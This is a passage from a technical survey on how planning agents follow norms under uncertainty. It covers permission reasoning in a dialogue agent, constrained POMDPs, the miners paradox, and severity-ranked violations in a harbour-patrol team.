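Olson and colleagues instead work out what Karli currently permits from everything she has said. They store each instruction with the context in which it applies, the behaviour it covers and its status: obligatory, optional or impermissible. For private information, the agent assumes that sharing is forbidden unless it can prove otherwise. A permission lifts this ban unless one of two conditions defeats it:

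- Karli later stated a prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.
- Karli stated a prohibition, earlier or later, that covers the behaviour in question but only part of what the permission covers.

The order of the instructions therefore matters only in some cases. If Karli first says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children and later says "do not share my medical records", the children lose access. If she gives the instructions in the opposite order, the one about the children is an exception to the ban, and they keep access. But a narrow ban, such as one on telling her husband about her prescriptions, limits a general permission to share her records, whichever came first. Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same behaviour both permissible and impermissible in the same context.

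Olson and colleagues built the rules into SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns what users like and whom it may tell. Before it answers a question about a user, it checks whether that user permits the answer. In one test dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids the agent to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is that the agent can't say, because the two instructions overlap and the prohibition takes precedence. SocialBot replied correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which the researchers generated to cover every type of conflict. All the dialogues concern a single action, sharing a preference. The result shows that the program applies its rules correctly to simple sentences, but not how well it would handle real conversations.

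The method does not handle chance. A plan is a list of actions with conditions that must hold before it starts. The system has no transition probabilities and does not estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation. Norms only block plans and never create goals. When Karli says the agent must tell her children about her health, the agent treats this as permission and does not set out to tell them. Because it has no duties to act, it would never count itself as having missed a deadline.

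Combining the two approaches would mean rebuilding the automata and the product MDP whenever somebody changed a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention earlier work by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes that replans when new LTL tasks arrive, so this is possible in principle, though the exponential growth makes each change require a lot of computation. Other researchers have studied how a system can revise norms itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) cites an analysis by Dell'Anna and colleagues of how much computation it takes to create and revise conditional norms with deadlines.

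## Following norms when the agent cannot see the full state

SocialBot can always tell whether one of Plato's instructions applies, because it knows who is asking and about what. The delivery robot cannot tell whether its prohibition applies, because it cannot see into the room. Its owner first has to decide what the norm should be about:

- The actual state. The robot must not enter while someone is asleep.
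- The robot's belief. The robot must not enter while its probability for a sleeper is above some limit.
- The robot's efforts to find out. The robot must take a reading before it enters.

A norm about the actual state covers what matters to the sleeper, but the robot can violate it after doing everything right. The robot can always comply with a norm about its belief, because it knows the belief and can take the detour. But complying doesn't guarantee that the sleeper stays asleep, and a robot with the wrong error rates for its sensor may regularly wake people without violating the norm. A duty to take a reading is the easiest to check from a log, but it achieves little on its own, since a robot that takes two readings and then enters regardless of the results has fulfilled it.

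Norms about beliefs can also be temporal formulas built from basic statements such as "the probability of a sleeper is below 0.05". *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) handles objectives about perception by planning in a product MDP, where each state pairs a belief with an automaton state.

### The miners case

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and a flood is coming. The rescuers do not know which shaft the miners are in. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but blocking it would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns.

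| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | All saved | All drown |
| Block B | All drown | All saved |
| Block neither | Nine saved | Nine saved |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If the miners are in A with probability $p$, blocking A saves $10p$ of them on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither only if $p$ is above 0.9. A rescuer who did what would be right in the most likely state would block A even at $p=0.6$. That saves six miners on average and leaves a 40% chance that all ten drown.

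Their other example is a blind intersection on a country road. A driver ought not to speed through, even though there is very probably no car coming and speeding would be best if there were none. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, speeding through would be acceptable, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes, so the size of the harm matters too. Similarly, after one "empty" reading, the room is most likely unoccupied, but that does not settle whether the delivery robot should go in.

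Blocking neither shaft is never the best action for someone who knows where the miners are. A planner that works out the best action for each possible state and then picks from those actions would therefore never consider it, and would also never give up anything to get a sensor reading.

### Objective and subjective "ought"

The miners case is also a paradox. It seems that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. This contradicts the verdict that they ought to block neither.

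Objectivists think that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known or unknown, so they reject the verdict that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Critics usually object that nobody deciding what to do has all the facts. G. E. Moore answered that one may be justified in saying that one ought to do something if it is probably the best action. This doesn't help the objectivist here, because the rescuers are certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best action in light of all the facts.

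Subjectivists think people ought to do whatever is best given what they know. They keep the verdict and replace the two conditionals with weaker ones, such as "if we know that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this view cannot explain advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser is disagreeing with the rescuers, not describing what would be best given their ignorance.

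If "ought" has both an objective and a subjective sense, as many philosophers think, then the adviser and the rescuers are using different senses and don't disagree. Two senses are also too few, because an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are may still know more than the rescuers about how the water will flow, and the best action given that knowledge may not be the best in either sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the argument is invalid, because modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", does not always work for such conditionals. They argue that the rule still works in most ordinary uses.

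*A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2025) builds on the view that "ought" is relative to a body of information. A blog post, *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), disputes the claim that the rescuers objectively ought to "block a shaft", because they might block the wrong one and kill everyone. Writing norms for machines carries the same danger, since shortening a correct, specific instruction can make it disastrous.

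A planner doesn't need a theory of "ought". It can attach the violation cost to the actual state, as an objectivist would, and choose the action with the best average over its belief, as a subjectivist would. Advice is then another observation that changes the belief and perhaps the action. The ordering of situations that Prakken and Sergot use is not enough to calculate this average. It ranks situations where the rescuers have blocked the correct shaft as best, but doesn't give the probability of the other situations or how much worse they are.

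### Logical knowledge in a POMDP

Nickles and Rettinger use a deontic dynamic logic to correct a POMDP. In this logic, $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in every state that action $\alpha$ can lead to, so a prohibition on $\alpha$ is written $[\alpha]V$, where $V$ means that a violation has occurred. The action can be compound, such as one action followed by another, a choice between two, or two at once.

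The agent has a POMDP, parts of which may be wrong, and a set of formulas that it takes to be certain. Nickles and Rettinger suggest several ways to combine them:

- If a formula implies that action $a$ cannot lead from $s$ to $s'$, set $T(s,a,s')$ to zero.
- If a formula implies that the agent cannot be in $s'$ after its last action, set $b'(s')$ to zero and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
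- Leave the probabilities alone and attach the formula to the belief as a note, which the agent can use if it is able to interpret it.

A program can find contradictions only if its input specifies which facts hold in which states. An ordinary POMDP does not include this information, so the designer has to add it.

Nickles and Rettinger treat norms separately from factual knowledge. If an action is always forbidden, they replace its reward with a negative number. As with the other penalties discussed earlier, the agent may still take the action if enough reward follows.

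Forbidden sequences of actions are harder to handle. One of Nickles and Rettinger's proposals uses a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. Each memory state specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next memory state. Suppose the delivery robot must not open a door and then drive away from it. A designer could compute the best controller without this norm and then remove every path that completes the sequence. The robot would still open the door but then stop beside it, because the controller would have no next step. Nickles and Rettinger acknowledge this flaw and think sending the robot to a random memory state would be no improvement.

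They prefer to lower the values of forbidden sequences while the planner is still searching for a policy, so that it can account for the loss before the robot opens the door. One version lowers the values of the beliefs that the sequence leads to. Another lowers the values of the controller's memory states, but they say judging this version would require extensive experiments.

Nickles and Rettinger did not implement any of these proposals. For sequences of the agent's own actions, the product with an automaton is more practical. An agent always knows what it has done, so it always knows the state of an automaton that reads only its actions, however little else it can see.

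### Why deleting states is dangerous

Deleting a state from the belief is safe only if the state really is impossible. Suppose the delivery robot's formulas include "nobody is in the room after six". At seven, the robot sets the probability of a sleeper to zero. The sensor then reports "occupied" five times in a row. Since a reading does not change the room, the robot's new probability for a sleeper is

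$$b'(\text{asleep}) = \frac{0.9\times b(\text{asleep})}{\Pr(\text{occupied})} = \frac{0.9\times 0}{\Pr(\text{occupied})} = 0$$

every time. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero times any number is zero. The robot explains all five readings as false alarms and goes in. If it had started with a probability of one in a million instead, enough "occupied" readings would eventually have convinced it.

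The probability can rise above zero again only if the model allows people to walk into an empty room. Even then, a robot that applies the formula after every update will delete the occupied state again. If the sensor never gave false alarms, an "occupied" reading would have probability zero in the robot's model, and the update would divide by zero.

A designer can avoid the problem by deleting only logically impossible states, such as a robot being in two rooms at once, and giving every other state at least a small probability. This is especially important when the formula comes from a rule about people, since someone may be asleep in the storeroom even if a rule forbids sleeping there.

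### Constrained and chance-constrained POMDPs

A constrained POMDP updates the belief by Bayes' rule alone and limits the expected violation cost to a budget $d$. It is defined like a constrained MDP, except that the policy can depend only on the agent's past actions and observations. The cost still depends on the actual state, so the norm is about the state, and the agent follows it as well as its information allows.

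A chance-constrained POMDP limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state. *RAO* (Santana, Thiebaux and Williams, 2016) derives a formula for the execution risk, the probability of a violation from a given belief onward. Its algorithm searches forward through the beliefs the agent might come to hold. It computes a lower bound on the execution risk of each branch and drops the branch if that lower bound exceeds the allowed limit. The paper tests the algorithm on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions.

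The algorithm finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. As *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out, this excludes randomised policies, such as the delivery robot's policy of randomly taking one or two readings.

### One method in full

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, turn a constrained POMDP into a constrained MDP by having the agent forget everything except its recent history. The method works as follows:

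1. Choose a window length $l$. The agent remembers its last $l$ actions and last $l+1$ observations. Each possible content of this window, $g$, becomes a state of the new MDP.
2. Give each window a belief. Apply Bayes' rule to the window as if it were the whole history, beginning with the original starting probabilities. Use this belief to average the rewards and costs, and to predict the next observation and so the next window.
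3. Start with a policy $\pi^0$ that chooses every action with equal probability, and with a multiplier $\lambda^0=0$.
4. Estimate $Q^k(g,a)$, the expected total of reward minus $\lambda^k$ times cost if the agent takes action $a$ at window $g$ and then follows $\pi^k$. Also estimate $V_c^k$, the expected total cost of $\pi^k$.
5. Shift the policy towards better actions, with a step size $\eta_1$:
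$$\pi^{k+1}(a\mid g)\ \propto\ \pi^k(a\mid g)\,\exp\big(\eta_1 Q^k(g,a)\big).$$
6. Raise the multiplier if the policy costs too much, and lower it otherwise:
$$\lambda^{k+1}=\lambda^k+\eta_2\,(V_c^k-d'),$$
where $d'$ is the budget in the new MDP. Keep the result between zero and a fixed maximum.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a set number of rounds $K$.

The multiplier is again the penalty implied by the constraint, and the method searches for the penalty and the policy together. If the model is known, a linear program can solve the new MDP directly. Zaccaria and colleagues do not assume a known model, so the agent has to estimate the values in step 4 from experience.

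Forgetting is harmless only if old observations stop mattering. The analysis assumes filter stability, which means that each new action and observation brings any two beliefs closer together by at least a factor of $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. If costs per step lie between 0 and 1, a policy's total cost in the new MDP then differs from its true cost by at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

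The designer can make up for this by setting $d'=d-\delta(l)$. Every policy that meets the tighter budget in the new MDP also meets the original budget.

This guarantee can require a lot of memory. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.5$, a window of 15 actions reduces $\delta(l)$ to about 0.6, while the total cost can be as high as 100. With four actions and five possible observations, there are about $10^{20}$ windows of that length. The bound is a worst case, and shorter windows may work well in practice. But with a shorter window, the designer has no proof that the policy stays within budget.

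The delivery robot does not satisfy filter stability, because the room does not change between readings and an old "occupied" reading is as informative as a new one. This does not matter here because a window of two readings covers everything the robot can observe before it chooses, but it would matter for a robot that could take fifty readings.

Zaccaria and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average excess cost over the $K$ rounds both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from the errors due to forgetting and estimation. Because these are averages, a policy that is under budget in one round can offset one that is over budget in another. As they note, the result also doesn't guarantee how well the final policy performs, which an owner would presumably want to use. They tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where the agent observed only labels such as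 "edge" and "near hazard". Both averages came close to zero, and longer windows brought them closer.

Other methods reuse existing planners. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also adjusts multipliers, but solves an ordinary POMDP in each round with any available solver. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) changes the planner's cost measure to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the possibilities. After one "empty" observation, the delivery robot assigns probability 0.051 to a sleeper being present. With $\alpha=0.05$, the worst possibilities therefore all include a sleeper, and the planner scores entering as if someone were certainly asleep. The planner represents its belief by a sample of $n$ possible states, and the error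 bound is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$, so halving $\alpha$ requires a sample four times as large for the same bound.

### Risk before and after looking

If the delivery robot plans to read its sensor once and enter on "empty", the probability of a violation is 0.03 before the reading and 0.051 after an "empty" reading. The first probability is lower because it also covers the runs in which the robot takes the detour instead of entering.

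A constrained POMDP limits only the risk calculated before the agent acts. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequences with a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover can observe tunnel A with 80% accuracy, and its expected damage must not exceed 5 units.

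The rover's expected cost in tunnel A is 8 if it observes rocks and 2 if it observes none. The two observations are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5 and is the optimal policy. In half of all runs, the rover therefore observes rocks and still takes tunnel A, even though tunnel B is free. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover planned again after observing rocks, it would choose tunnel B, so the original plan also conflicts with the later one.

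Their solution is to apply the constraint after every possible history. The expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed the budget. The agent keeps track of the remaining budget, which starts at $d$ and changes after each action according to

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the action given the belief at that moment. With the pair of belief and remaining budget as the state, the Bellman equation works again and some deterministic policy is always optimal, if any policy satisfies the constraint. This is still weaker than ruling out violations altogether, since the agent may be unlucky.

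Ho and colleagues compared their planner with several others, including the method from Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, which limits only the risk beforehand. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the remaining budget became negative:

| Task | Violation rate, Walraven and Spaan | Violation rate, Ho and colleagues | Reward, Walraven and Spaan | Reward, Ho and colleagues |
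|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 0.51 | 0 | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind a door | 0.75 | 0 | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 0.51 | 0 | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 0.41 | 0 | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 0.36 | 0 | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 0.50 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.03 |

The comparison of violation rates is somewhat unfair, because Walraven and Spaan's method was not designed to meet the stricter constraint. The table is more useful for showing how much reward is lost by meeting that constraint, which ranges from almost nothing to well over a third. Replanning at every step with the older method did not solve the problem. In the tunnels, it reduced the violation rate to 0.31 and the reward to 1.22. The new planner handles only one kind of cost and may never finish on some problems.

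For the delivery robot with a bound of 0.02, the stricter constraint rules out the mixture that earned 6.94, because under that mixture the robot sometimes enters after a single "empty" reading, when the risk is two and a half times the bound. The robot should instead take up to two readings, which earns 6.214.

The appropriate limit depends on whose risk it is meant to control. A building manager responsible for thousands of deliveries may care mainly about how many people the robots wake in total, which the risk beforehand measures. Someone a robot has just woken will want to know what the robot believed when it opened the door.

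The stricter limit can also give the robot a reason not to look. If the limit were 0.4, the robot could enter on its initial belief of 0.3 and earn 10. A free reading could only lower its expected reward, since a reading of "occupied" would raise its belief to 0.659 and force it to take the detour. If the limit instead applies to the risk beforehand, a free reading can never reduce the best achievable reward, because the robot may ignore it. An owner who limits the risk at the moment of acting should therefore also require the robot to look before it acts.

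### Repair duties with a hidden trigger

Contrary-to-duty obligations apply only after a violation, which the agent may be unable to observe. Suppose the delivery robot must report to the manager if it has entered a room where someone is sleeping. The room is dark, and the robot leaves without learning whether anyone was there. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method does not help here, because it requires the full state.

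The difference between the two kinds of conditional in the miners case also applies here. Under the norm "If you have disturbed someone, report it", what matters is whether the robot in fact disturbed someone, so it can be sure of obeying only by reporting after every entry. Under "If you know that you have disturbed someone, report it", a robot whose sensor always has some chance of error would never have to report anything, because it never knows for certain that it has disturbed someone.

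A POMDP allows a compromise. The designer adds a flag to the hidden state that records whether a violation has happened, and the robot keeps a probability $b$ that the flag is set. If a missed report costs $m$ and a false report costs $f$, reporting has the lower expected cost when

$$b\,m>(1-b)\,f,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad b>\frac{f}{f+m}.$$

When a violation would be serious and reporting takes little effort, the robot should report even if it has probably done nothing wrong. It may also be worth going back to check, if that would not disturb anyone. The report could also state the probability that the robot committed a violation, so that the manager does not mistake a suspected violation for a confirmed one.

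A simpler remedy is to choose a trigger that the robot can observe. The robot can always detect when it has opened a door, so its owner could require it to log every entry. A person would then find out whether anyone was asleep. This produces more reports, but the robot can no longer avoid the duty to report by being uncertain.

### What planners can compute

Exact planning with hidden states is practical only for small problems. With four actions and five observations, there are about $10^{13}$ possible histories after ten steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Few computer scientists expect that a fast general algorithm exists for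 such problems. Zaccaria and colleagues note that when the model is also unknown, an agent may need exponentially many samples to learn a good policy. Planning for a team is harder still, because each member also has to allow for what the others may have seen.

When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold, or whether some policy almost surely eventually stops violating a norm for good. The second question becomes decidable if policies are limited to finite memory.

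Some questions are easier because the exact probabilities do not matter. Whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 is decidable, though the computation takes exponential time in the worst case. For a prohibition with zero tolerance, the agent only needs to track the belief support, which is the set of states that have nonzero probability under its current belief. A POMDP with $n$ states has infinitely many beliefs but only $2^n-1$ supports. Some shields also check the support during execution.

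In all other cases, planners approximate. With discounting, a planner can ignore steps far in the future because they hardly affect the total. It can also limit either the policy's memory or the number of beliefs it considers.

A finite-state controller also limits memory, but one memory state can preserve an "occupied" reading from an hour ago, which Zaccaria and colleagues' window would have dropped. Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, observes that finite-state controllers can come arbitrarily close to an optimal policy, and that the agent can follow one without computing a belief. According to *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, finding the best controller of a given size is also intractable, but the paper's algorithms can find one relatively quickly in POMDPs with suitable structure.

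Planners that limit the number of beliefs usually plan during execution and look only at what might follow from the present belief. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), which deals with temporal-logic objectives in POMDPs, describes a widely used one called POMCP. It represents the belief by a set of sampled states, called particles. The planner picks a particle at random and simulates what happens next. After history $h$, it tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

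$$V(ha)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$

where $V(ha)$ is the average result of $a$ so far, $N$ counts the visits, and the constant $c$ determines how strongly the planner favours actions it has seldom tried. After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the best average and starts again from its next observation.

This kind of approximation can be risky for an agent with norms. After two "empty" readings, the delivery robot's probability for a sleeper is 0.0067, so a set of a hundred particles may well contain no sleeper. If it contains none, the approximation has in effect deleted that state from the belief by accident. Every simulation then takes place in an empty room, and the planner calculates no risk in entering.

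## Ranking violations by severity and repairing them

A planner that weighs norms against each other needs to know how bad each violation is. Most of the planners described so far take severity as a number and add the numbers up, so enough minor violations outweigh a grave one. *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of confidential documents. Suppose disclosing a "Top Secret" document carries ten times the penalty of disclosing a "Secret" one. A planner that adds penalties treats ten secret disclosures as exactly as bad as one top secret disclosure, even if whoever set the penalties only meant that top secret documents matter much more.

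Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2018), in *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, call this the additive fallacy. The name comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who used it for the broader assumption that every morally relevant factor adds its own separate amount to how good or bad an act is. Gasparini and colleagues point out that legal systems sort offences into levels, such as misdemeanours and felonies, and that authorities decide on a sanction only afterwards, when they know the circumstances. An agent planning ahead often knows only that some violations are worse than others.

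Making the grave penalty much larger than the minor one preserves the ranking when outcomes are certain and the number of violations is limited. If a task lasts twenty steps and the agent can commit at most one minor violation per step, a grave penalty more than twenty times the minor one ensures that no number of minor violations adds up to a grave one. But when outcomes are uncertain, a grave violation with a small enough probability has a lower expected penalty than a minor one that is sure to happen, whatever the ratio between the penalties. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) gives the general result that a single number can represent a strict ranking of costs if the costs are whole numbers, but not if they can take any real value. Expected numbers of violations vary continuously, so a planner that must follow a strict ranking in every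 problem has to keep the severity levels separate.

### Norms for guarding a harbour

Gasparini and colleagues work with a team that guards a restricted stretch of water around a harbour. Its members are a drone, a helicopter and, in some tests, a patrol boat. The team has five norms:

- O1: A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
- O2: If no drone is monitoring the area, a helicopter must.
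- O3: If the team detects an unauthorised boat, at least one member must intercept it.
- O4: If nobody intercepts a detected boat, the team must report it to headquarters.
- O5: Drones must not reveal their location.

O2 and O4 are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once the team has broken O1 or O3. The norms can also conflict because of physical facts. A drone that intercepts a boat gives away its location, so if no other member is free, the team has to break either O3 or O5.

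The designer also ranks the violations by severity. Failing to intercept a boat (O3) or to report it (O4) is worse than leaving the area unwatched (O2), which is worse than monitoring without the drone (O1) or revealing the drone's location (O5). The order is partial because the designer does not rank O3 against O4 or O1 against O5.

### From violations to ranks

To compare two situations, the method ignores the norms that both violate. Situation $w$ is better than situation $w'$ if

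- $w'$ violates at least one norm that $w$ satisfies, and
- for every norm that only $w$ violates, there is a more severe norm that only $w'$ violates.

For example, if the drone intercepts a boat while the helicopter monitors the area, this violates O1 and O5. If the drone keeps monitoring instead and the team merely reports the boat, this violates only O3. The first situation is better despite having two violations, because O3 is more severe than both O1 and O5. No number of less severe violations can outweigh a more severe one.

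The comparison also ranks a repaired violation above an unrepaired one. A team that fails to intercept a boat but reports it violates only O3, while a team that does neither violates both O3 and O4, so the designer does not need a separate rule saying that reporting is better. For the same reason, a cottage with a white fence ranks above one with a fence of another colour.

Gasparini and colleagues prove that the relation is transitive and contains no cycles, so a program can turn it into ranks. A situation has rank 1 if no situation is better. Otherwise its rank is one more than the highest rank among the situations that are better than it. The harbour norms produce 15 ranks, including these:

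| Rank | Situation | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone monitors, patrol boat intercepts | None |
| 3 | Helicopter monitors, drone intercepts | O1, O5 |
| 4 | Helicopter intercepts, nobody monitors | O1, O2 |
| 6 | Drone monitors, nobody intercepts, team reports | O3 |
| 7 | Helicopter monitors, nobody intercepts, team reports | O1, O3 |
| 11 | Drone monitors, nobody intercepts or reports | O3, O4 |
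| 15 | Nobody monitors, intercepts or reports, and the drone reveals its location | All five |

### Comparing whole runs

A planner has to compare runs, which pass through many situations. The simplest approach is to penalize each step by its rank, but this reintroduces the additive fallacy. Gasparini and colleagues show this with three runs of three steps each, where the worst rank is 6. They replace the penalty for a state of rank $r$ with $\varepsilon^{6-r}$, where $\varepsilon$ is an unknown, very small quantity. The idea comes from Blai Bonet and Judea Pearl, who developed a theory of MDPs for cases where one knows only the rough size of rewards and probabilities.

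| Run | Ranks of its states | Total with ranks as penalties | Total with powers of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1, 6, 1 | −8 | $-1-2\varepsilon^5$ |
| $h_2$ | 4, 4, 1 | −9 | $-2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^5$ |
| $h_3$ | 4, 3, 3 | −10 | $-\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$ |

Adding the ranks makes $h_1$ the best run, although it is the only one that reaches rank 6. With powers of $\varepsilon$, the planner compares totals lexicographically, starting with the coefficient of $\varepsilon^0$ and moving to higher powers until it finds a difference. The coefficient of $\varepsilon^0=1$ is −1 for $h_1$ and 0 for the other two runs, so $h_1$ is the worst. The other two first differ at $\varepsilon^2$, where $h_2$ has −2 and $h_3$ has −1, so $h_3$ is the best. This reverses the order given by adding the ranks.

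When outcomes are uncertain, each of these numbers becomes an expected number of steps. The planner first minimises the expected number at the worst rank, then at the next worst, and so on. Unlike a chance constraint, this gives the team a reason to avoid a second grave violation after the first.

The ranks have a side effect that Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge. If the team breaks O1 and O5 in the same step, that step has rank 3. If it breaks them one at a time in consecutive steps, each step has rank 2. The planner therefore strictly prefers to break them separately, although one might expect the two runs to be equally bad.

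The effect is more troubling for grave violations. In the table, leaving a boat unintercepted has rank 6 if the drone is monitoring and rank 7 if the helicopter is. No number of steps at rank 6 outweighs one step at rank 7, so the planner would choose nineteen steps of unintercepted boats with the drone monitoring over one such step with the helicopter monitoring. The designer's severity order does not imply that O1 matters this much. Gasparini and colleagues consider ranking the norms themselves and counting the violations at each level, which would treat simultaneous and separate violations alike. But they do not see how that version could make failing to report a boat worse than failing to intercept it.

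### Planning for the team

A normative Dec-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps and with these powers of $\varepsilon$ as the team's reward. Finding even a near-optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which implies that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The normative version is at least as hard. Gasparini and colleagues therefore adapt an approximate planner called Point-Based Policy Generation, which builds policies backwards from the end:

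1. Start at the last step, where a policy is a single action for each member.
2. Move back one step, and use a heuristic to choose belief states that the team might reach by then.
3. For each chosen belief and each joint action, build a candidate policy. It gives the probabilities with which each member, after each possible observation, continues with one of the policies kept from the following step.
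4. Improve these probabilities for one member at a time with a linear program, leaving the other members' probabilities fixed. Repeat until no member can improve the result alone.
5. Keep the best few candidates and go back to step 2, until the policies cover the whole task.

The linear program in step 4 normally maximises a single number. One way to get that number is to replace $\varepsilon$ with $1/\rho$ for some large $\rho$. A large enough $\rho$ gives the same answer as the lexicographic comparison, but the proof does not show how to find such a $\rho$.

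The alternative is a sequence of linear programs, one for each rank, starting with the worst. Each later program improves the result for its own rank, under constraints that protect the results for all worse ranks. The "greedy" version stops at the first rank whose violations the team cannot avoid. This saves time, but if a grave violation remains possible, no linear program is run to reduce the less severe ones.

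The most-critical-states heuristic changes step 2. It simulates the team to find which states the team can reach and how often. For each state $s$, it multiplies the probability of reaching $s$ by the value the team could achieve from there if every member could see everything. It then builds its beliefs only from states for which this product is below a negative threshold, meaning that they contribute a lot to the expected severity. A planner that samples likely states may miss an improbable disaster, as with the hundred particles that contain no sleeper. This heuristic concentrates on disasters, though it can only keep states that its simulations have reached.

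### The harbour experiment

Gasparini and colleagues tested the planner in a 20-step simulation and repeated each test 20 times. A team member detected an unauthorised boat in its own area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if the team member was monitoring. Intercepting and reporting each took two steps and succeeded with probability 0.8. At every step, each unauthorised boat outside the restricted area entered it with probability 0.11, and each one inside left with probability 0.3.

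There were three versions. Two agents facing three boats could not intercept them all. Three agents facing two boats could comply with every norm. Three agents facing three boats might have to choose between intercepting all of them and keeping watch. The mean planning times, in seconds, were:

| Agents | Boats | Single linear program | Single program with critical states | Greedy sequence | Greedy sequence with critical states |
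|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 32 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 185 | 147 | 112 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 7,609 | 5,376 | 4,985 | 3,236 |

Together, the two improvements more than halved the planning time in the hardest version. The greedy sequence made no significant difference with two agents and three boats. Gasparini and colleagues think this is because a team with too few members cannot easily rule out the worst strategies, so the sequence has little to cut short.

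The paper reports no significant differences in policy quality, but its averages do not entirely fit this. With three agents, two boats and the single linear program, the critical-states heuristic improved the average score by about a quarter, far more than the scores varied between repeats. The score also gives each rank much more weight than the one below it, so it would barely change if the faster planner neglected the minor norms.

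The planned policies scored far better than random ones, but random policies are easy to beat. The method does not guarantee a policy close to the best possible. Gasparini and colleagues had no other planner that accepts this kind of reward, so they compared versions of their own. They ran these comparisons in a single invented scenario.

The model also evaluates each norm on one situation at a time, so it cannot represent norms with deadlines. The 2016 version by Gasparini and colleagues handles deadlines by adding the status of each norm to the state, much as a product MDP does. With two agents and three boats, this increased the number of states from 781 to 28,360.

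### When a strict ranking is too strict

Unlike the harbour team, which has only norms to consider, the delivery robot also has a parcel to deliver, so its designer must decide how to rank ordinary rewards against norm violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* ranks rewards last. Its agent picks the available actions that minimise violations and uses reward only to break ties.

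A delivery robot built this way always takes the detour, as it must under sure compliance, even if the reward for using the room is a million. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, make the same objection to strict rankings in general, calling them "too rigid" because they rule out taking a minimal risk for a large saving.

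People do not follow a strict ranking in practice. Most would say that avoiding a death matters more than any amount of coffee, yet they drive to the café despite the small risk of killing someone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours ranking moral requirements strictly, and gives the example of a robot that is not allowed to drive to fetch a coffee because a higher-ranked requirement forbids killing. The paper acknowledges that such constraints are much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain, but suggests they can still work if other safeguards can bring the system into a safe state.

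Exact ties are rare once probabilities are involved, so the reward would almost never affect the decision. If both of the delivery robot's options carried some risk, it would choose the less risky one even if the risks differed by one in a billion, which is far less than the error in any estimate of them. A strict ranking of outcomes may well be reasonable, but applying it to small differences in probability commits the planner to trades that hardly anyone would make.

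### Slack between levels

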